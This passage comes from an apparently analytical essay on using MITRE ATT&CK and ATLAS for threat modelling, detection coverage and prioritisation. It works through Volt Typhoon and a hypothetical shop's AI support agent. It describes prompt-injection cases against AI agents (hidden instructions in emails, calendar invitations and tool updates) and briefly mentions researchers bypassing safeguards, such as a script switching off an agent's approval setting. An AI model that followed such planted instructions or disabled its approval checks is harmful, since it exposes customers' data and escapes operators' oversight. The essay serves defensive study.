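People can propose new ATLAS case studies through the submission process that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) set up, if the attack is one that someone is willing to describe in public. For sensitive cases, MITRE launched a separate service, AI Incident Sharing, in October 2024. Organizations can submit accounts of real incidents, and a group of trusted members receives them in anonymized form.

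Private sharing can warn other companies sooner and reduces the risk to the victim. But outsiders can't trace anonymized accounts to a source, which was also a drawback of MITRE's earlier collection of ATT&CK sightings. Such accounts may help members decide what to look for without giving ATLAS's readers anything they can check.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two exercises with AI companies, other businesses and foreign partners on how companies and agencies should cooperate during an attack. The *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes how participants talked through an imagined AI security incident to find out what they would need to share and with whom. The second exercise tested a draft playbook for this cooperation.

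The playbook could make attacks easier to report, but it isn't a collection of attacks. In September 2025 the exercise page offered one downloadable scenario, from the first exercise. Companies can practise with it, but the incident is imagined, so it isn't evidence of what attackers do.

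## What defenders can and cannot do with each evidence base

A security team might use a catalogue entry to name an attack in a report or to decide how to spend next year's budget. The budget decision needs much better evidence. The table lists seven common uses, starting with those that need the least evidence about real attackers.

| Use | Evidence it needs | ATT&CK | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Clear definitions of attacks that are at least possible | Yes, though people apply the names differently | Yes, with the same problem |
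| Threat modelling | What an attacker could do, and the access they would need | Yes, for networks | Yes, for the AI parts of a system |
| Red-team planning | Steps that have worked somewhere | Yes | Yes, often in more detail |
| Writing detections | Traces that set the attack apart from ordinary activity | Traces for many techniques, but ordinary activity differs between networks | Traces in some case studies, with the same limit |
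| Finding gaps | The different ways to carry out each technique, and a test of the defences against them | A partial list | A shorter list |
| Adversary emulation | The documented behaviour of a particular attacker | Yes, for many groups | For a few operations |
| Ranking what to fix first | Some idea of how often attackers use each technique | Only roughly | No |

### Names, threat models and red-team plans

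Government agencies used ATT&CK's names when they warned about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that has broken into American critical infrastructure. Their advisory, CISA's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, lists the group's activity by tactic and technique. It also specifies version 14 of the catalogue, so readers can look up what each name meant at the time. A company that has never heard of Volt Typhoon can compare the list with its own defences. The names would work just as well for this purpose even if some of the other techniques in ATT&CK had never been used in a real attack.

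People can use the same list of technique names in different ways. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examined the detection rules in three commercial security products. The researchers found 37 specific threats, counting malware, attackers and software flaws, that the rules of at least two products mentioned. The vendors often gave different technique labels to rules for the same threat, and the researchers considered the competing labels equally valid. Two analysts with different products could therefore reach different conclusions about the same attacker. Better evidence about attackers wouldn't solve this, because the categories overlap. ATLAS has a similar problem, as its mislabelled prompt injections show.

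Threat modelling means working out how someone could attack a system, often before anyone has built it. A single demonstration, or sometimes just a sound argument, is enough reason to include an attack, so ATLAS is as useful as ATT&CK for this work. A team that builds an AI product needs both, because ATLAS covers instructions hidden in a document, while ATT&CK has more on what an intruder can do with a stolen server password.

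A threat model also has to include the conditions an attack depends on. The Morris II worm, for example, needs an assistant that stores incoming mail and consults that mail when drafting replies, so a designer can rule it out by omitting that feature. Conditions like this are easier to find in a step-by-step ATLAS case study than in a one-sentence ATT&CK procedure.

Red teams benefit from the same detail. A tester can try the calendar invitation that fooled Gemini on a company's own assistant without having to invent the attack. If it succeeds, the company has a weakness to fix. But published attacks become less reliable as vendors fix flaws and replace models. A failed attempt shows only that this wording didn't work in this place, so the tester should try other wordings and other places.

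### Emulating a known attacker

Emulation needs a record of what one attacker did, and ATT&CK has a good one for Volt Typhoon. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Volt Typhoon*, the group stole the Active Directory database, which holds the accounts and password data of a Windows network, and saved a copy in the Windows temporary folder. It also targeted the browsing history and stored passwords of network administrators, and packed stolen data into password-protected archives. ATT&CK cites a report for each of these actions. A test team can repeat them in a plausible order and check after each one whether the defenders noticed.

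Published reports can miss what even a well-documented attacker is doing. In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the telecommunications company Lumen, revealed that Volt Typhoon had been hiding its most sensitive intrusions behind Silent Train, a changing network of hijacked routers and servers. The group had started building the network before December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026). In the early relay chains, the group took over a home or office router, used it for one session and then restored it to its original state.

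Through Silent Train, the group exploited zero-days (flaws that attackers use before a fix exists) in the software that administrators use to manage whole networks. Control of that software let the group skip the usual, easily detected steps of moving from machine to machine. In several cases it also erased or altered logs. A company that had based its exercise on older reports might have spent much of the time looking for movement that Volt Typhoon no longer needed. The exercise would still have been useful because other intruders use the older methods, but passing it would have been weaker evidence of readiness for Volt Typhoon than the company thought.

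For AI systems, the Secure AI project has produced guidance and a structure for emulation playbooks. Cunningham and Dotter explain that the chatbot scenarios come with code for Ansible, a tool that sets up computers automatically, so testers can swap one language model for another. This is useful because a prompt that fails against one model may work against its replacement. In May 2026, MITRE still planned to release the code on GitHub and connect it to Caldera, its software for automating emulation.

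The chatbot scenarios copy a class of attack, so they are closer to scripted red-team tests. A team that wants to copy a real attacker can use a few of the ATLAS incidents instead. The Postmark attack may be the easiest to copy. Testers could offer colleagues a useful email tool for AI agents and, once people had installed it, release an update that copies every message to the testers. This would show whether the company checks updates to its agents' tools. But the record covers only one operation, so the testers would have to guess what the attacker would have done if the update had failed.

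### What "covered" means

Many teams look for gaps by colouring each technique in the ATT&CK matrix green if they have a detection rule for it and red if they don't. Virkud and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their security products worked, and they found at least 19 vendors that had used it in advertising.

The researchers checked how much of the matrix the three products covered. They used version 11 of ATT&CK, which had 191 techniques, and rules from October 2022. The last column counts only rules that the vendor scored as high or critical risk.

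| Product | Rules with ATT&CK labels | Techniques covered | Covered by high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 55% | No risk scores |
| Splunk | 911 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 48% | 26% |

About half of the coverage in Splunk and Elastic came from rules that their developers considered less urgent. Analysts are likely to look at those alerts last, or not at all.

None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques (28%). Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions to find out why. They judged that 21 had no effective method of detection, and MITRE had acknowledged this for 14 of them. Others take place where a security product on a company computer can't detect them, such as when an attacker studies the company's social media. Leaving a technique without a rule may therefore be sensible. A company that tried to cover every technique could end up with many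 rules that mostly raise false alarms.

The products have probably changed since 2022, and in October 2025 MITRE replaced ATT&CK's detection notes with detection strategies and analytics. More specific advice could help with the nine techniques whose detection methods the researchers found too vague, but it won't help a company detect someone reading its social media.

Virkud and colleagues counted labels and didn't test whether the rules caught anyone. *Beyond the Heatmap* (2026), by Feffer, who leads detection engineering at the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, takes a step towards measuring that. She calls each distinct way of carrying out a technique an implementation. For example, an intruder who wants Windows to run a program at a set time can use PowerShell, change the registry (Windows' store of settings) or use a dedicated command-line tool, and each method leaves different traces.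 If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, its implementation coverage is 2/8, even though the company's map marks the technique as covered.

The center's software also scores rules on robustness, which is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid setting off the rule, and precision, which is how well the rule separates attacks from harmless activity.

One of the Carbon Black rules that Virkud and colleagues reproduce shows why these scores matter. It detects the use of Wevtutil, a Windows program for managing event logs, to clear the logs. It excludes two kinds of command that administrators use legitimately, which improves its precision. It isn't very robust, because an intruder could probably avoid it by running a renamed copy of the program. It also wouldn't detect Volt Typhoon's use of Wevtutil to extract information from the logs. That behaviour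 belongs to a different technique, so missing it isn't a fault in the rule, but a team that noted only "we have a rule for Wevtutil" would overestimate what it could detect.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has since published a case study of Volt Typhoon's behaviour, which concludes that high technique coverage can hide gaps in implementation coverage and weaknesses in the robustness and precision of Windows detections. A companion study of 144 detection rules found that ATT&CK labels alone don't show how deep or how good the coverage is. These problems arise when a team treats a label on a rule as proof that the rule works. They don't come from weak evidence about the attacker, because Volt Typhoon is a real attacker with a detailed public record.

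Implementation coverage has limits too. The center built its list of implementations from ATT&CK's examples and from Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small scripted attacks, so the list leaves out unpublished methods. A language model did much of the sorting, and Feffer gives no error rate for it. The fraction also counts every implementation equally, so a company with 2/8 might detect the two that nearly all intruders use or two that hardly anyone uses.

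CardinalOps, a security vendor, found that company monitoring systems missed 79% of ATT&CK techniques and that 13% of their rules could never fire, often because a data source was misconfigured or a log lacked a necessary field (*Enterprise SIEMs Miss 79% of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, Supply & Demand Chain Executive). The 79% includes techniques that no rule could usefully detect. The broken rules are the more useful finding because a company can repair them without learning anything new about attackers.

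#### From a name to a working rule

Writing a rule is especially hard when an attack looks like ordinary work. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) calls a technique ambiguous if the usual data don't show whether the person meant harm. To choose between log sources for such techniques, the center scores each source on six measures:

- how rich and precise its data are
- how much data it produces
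- how soon after an event it reports
- how hard it is for an attacker to evade
- how many implementations it can detect
- how much context it adds about intent, for example from earlier steps in the attack

Seven companies helped validate the scoring. The center then asked users to try it on one or two techniques and report how their false alarms, workload and missed detections changed. Those results would show whether the method improves defence.

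Microsoft makes a similar distinction in CTI-REALM, a test for AI agents that do security work. Older tests measure whether a model can name the right ATT&CK technique, while CTI-REALM requires the agent to turn a threat report into a rule that works on data from real attacks.

The evidence on ATT&CK coverage is therefore mostly about detection rules. None of these figures shows whether companies whose maps mark more techniques as covered catch intruders sooner or suffer fewer breaches. MITRE's original cyber games were a closer test of that than a coverage map is.

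#### The same test for ATLAS

A rule with an ATLAS label would need the same checks. In the ATLAS case studies of indirect prompt injection, for example, researchers have hidden instructions in emails, calendar invitations, shared documents, web pages, tool descriptions and the files of software projects. A company that scans only incoming email could colour the technique green with an implementation coverage of 1/6. The fraction is more informative than the colour, although six is only a rough count of the implementations.

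The case studies also contain some evidence about whether defences work, because several researchers had to get past one. The Bard researcher got around Google's limits on loading content, and DepthFirst's script switched off OpenClaw's approval setting. These examples show that a sensible defence can fail, but not how often it succeeds. Measuring that would require running the same attacks with and without the defence and counting how many get through, ideally with attackers who know the defence is there.

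### Ranking what to fix first

Ranking by likelihood requires a frequency, and both published reports and vendors' detection data provide only a rough one. The security company Trellix reported a 41.4% fall in Chinese state-linked activity in the six months to September 2026. Its researchers warned that the fall might reflect different targets, different infrastructure or a change in what they could detect, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Nation-State Threat Activity Falls Sharply in Q2 and Q3 2026* (2026). Intrusions can also go undetected for years, as the China-linked group Weaver Ant did inside an Asian telecommunications company for more than four years, so a company that cut its defences because of the reported fall could be making a serious mistake.

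Agreement between vendors is weaker evidence than it seems. Virkud and colleagues ranked the techniques in each of three vendors' products by their share of the rules and compared the rankings. The correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.74, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The similarity could mean that all three vendors had worked out which techniques matter most, or that they had read the same public reports and shared whatever bias those reports have.

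ATT&CK can still support a rough ranking of techniques. One that dozens of groups have used over ten years is a safer priority for defenders than one with no recorded use. The center planned to return to the problem in 2026, and its *2025 Impact Report* includes renewed work on prioritizing techniques.

ATLAS has 18 incidents for 178 techniques and sub-techniques, too few to rank most of them even roughly by frequency. Its maturity labels rank the evidence for each technique, not how often attackers use it. Defenders can still rank AI attacks by how much harm they could do, how exposed their own system is and how cheaply they can fix the weakness. They need frequency data mainly when the fix is expensive.

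### Three techniques and a customer-service agent

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that answers customers by chat, reads their emails, and can look up orders and issue refunds of up to $200. The shop fine-tuned the agent's model on old support conversations. The security team has time for one project this quarter and is considering three entries in the July 2026 release of ATLAS.

| Technique | Maturity label | What could happen to the shop |
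|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Realized | A customer types instructions that get them a refund they aren't owed |
| Indirect prompt injection | Demonstrated | Hidden instructions in an email make the agent send out another customer's details |
| Reconstructing training data from a model's answers | Feasible | A stranger recovers names and addresses from old conversations |

The labels show that researchers have made hidden instructions work on realistic systems, so the team can't dismiss them as pure theory. They also show that only direct prompt injection has been used in a recorded incident. They don't show that anyone has used it to get a refund, or that it's the biggest risk to this shop.

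The team can answer several questions just by looking at how the agent works. If ordinary code checks every refund against the order and the shop's policy, a customer who talks the model into a refund still won't get the money. If the only check is a sentence in the model's instructions, each successful attempt could cost the shop $200. Reconstructing training data is a concern only if the shop left personal details, such as names and addresses, in the old conversations it trained on.

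Next the team reads a month of logs. It finds that someone tried to give the agent improper instructions in 30 of 20,000 chats (0.15%), and that none of these attempts led to a wrong refund. The shop now has its own attack rate, which it needed for the break-even rule for robust models and couldn't have gotten from ATLAS.

The team finds no hidden instructions in emails, but the log contains only the agent's replies and actions, not the emails it read. The search therefore provides almost no evidence that the emails were free of hidden instructions. SANS, a security training organization, describes the same mistake in ordinary networks, where an analyst searched web proxy logs for the digital fingerprints of files, which those logs don't contain.

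So the team has to test. It sends 200 emails with hidden instructions to a copy of the agent, and six of them make it reveal another customer's details. That is a success rate of 3%, which may sound tolerable. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance, the probability that at least one of 50 emails works is

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

A filter that stopped two-thirds of the successful emails would lower the success rate to 1%, but an attacker who made 50 attempts would still have about a 39% chance of at least one success. Limiting what the agent can reach would be safer. If it could open only the records of the customer whose email it was answering, hidden instructions couldn't make it reveal anyone else's.

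On these facts, the shop should start with indirect prompt injection, even though direct injection has the higher label. A shop with no refund check in its code and an agent that never reads email should start with direct injection. Neither shop can learn from its tests whether anyone will attack it, but the permission change is easy enough that the first shop can make it without knowing. That shop should also start recording the emails its agent reads, so that if it finds no attacks next year, it can count that as evidence.

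### Building a catalogue ahead of attacks

MITRE has continued to build catalogues before there are many attacks to record. In January 2026 MITRE (2026) introduced the Embedded Systems Threat Matrix, which covers the computers built into equipment such as vehicles, medical devices and weapons. It developed the matrix with a US Air Force office and based it on its own "proof-of-concept and theoretical research".

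The best argument for working this way is that some defences take years to put in place. A manufacturer can't easily redesign a vehicle's computer after selling a million of them, and a company that has given an agent access to everyone's records may find that its other systems now depend on that access. Suppose a defence costs c now and r later, that attacks would do harm h before the company added it, and that q is the probability of attackers adopting the technique during the system's life. Building the defence now is worthwhile if

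c < q × (r + h)

If a defence costs $50,000 now or $300,000 later, and an attack would do $200,000 of harm, acting now is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 10%. When something is expensive to change later, even an unlikely attack can justify early work.

A sceptic can reply that nobody knows q, and that the delays between demonstrations and real attacks in ATLAS vary too widely to help. It's also unclear how often attackers learn from researchers' papers, but a company suffers the same harm if the attacker thought of the method independently. The uncertainty about q is a problem, but it matters much less for cheap defences than for expensive ones.

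The main argument against a catalogue of possible attacks is that it can take time away from fixing ordinary weaknesses. A team that spends a month on hidden triggers in its models can't spend that month repairing broken detection rules. Fixing ordinary weaknesses would have helped against ShadowRay and LLM Jacking, and Volt Typhoon's routers had another such weakness, exposed web interfaces. Managers who see a long list of clever attacks on models may also conclude that AI security is a specialist subject, separate from passwords and permissions.

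ATLAS does list ordinary techniques too, and its maturity filter lets a busy team begin with those that real attackers have used. For AI agents, the two kinds of work also overlap. Limiting which records the shop's agent can open protects customers against hidden instructions in a malicious email, theft of the agent's password, and simple mistakes by the model.

This reply is much less convincing for defences with only one use. Making a model robust, for example, doesn't protect against a stolen password. A company that hasn't fixed its open servers and broken rules should usually do that first, unless the model is itself the security product, as it was for Cylance.
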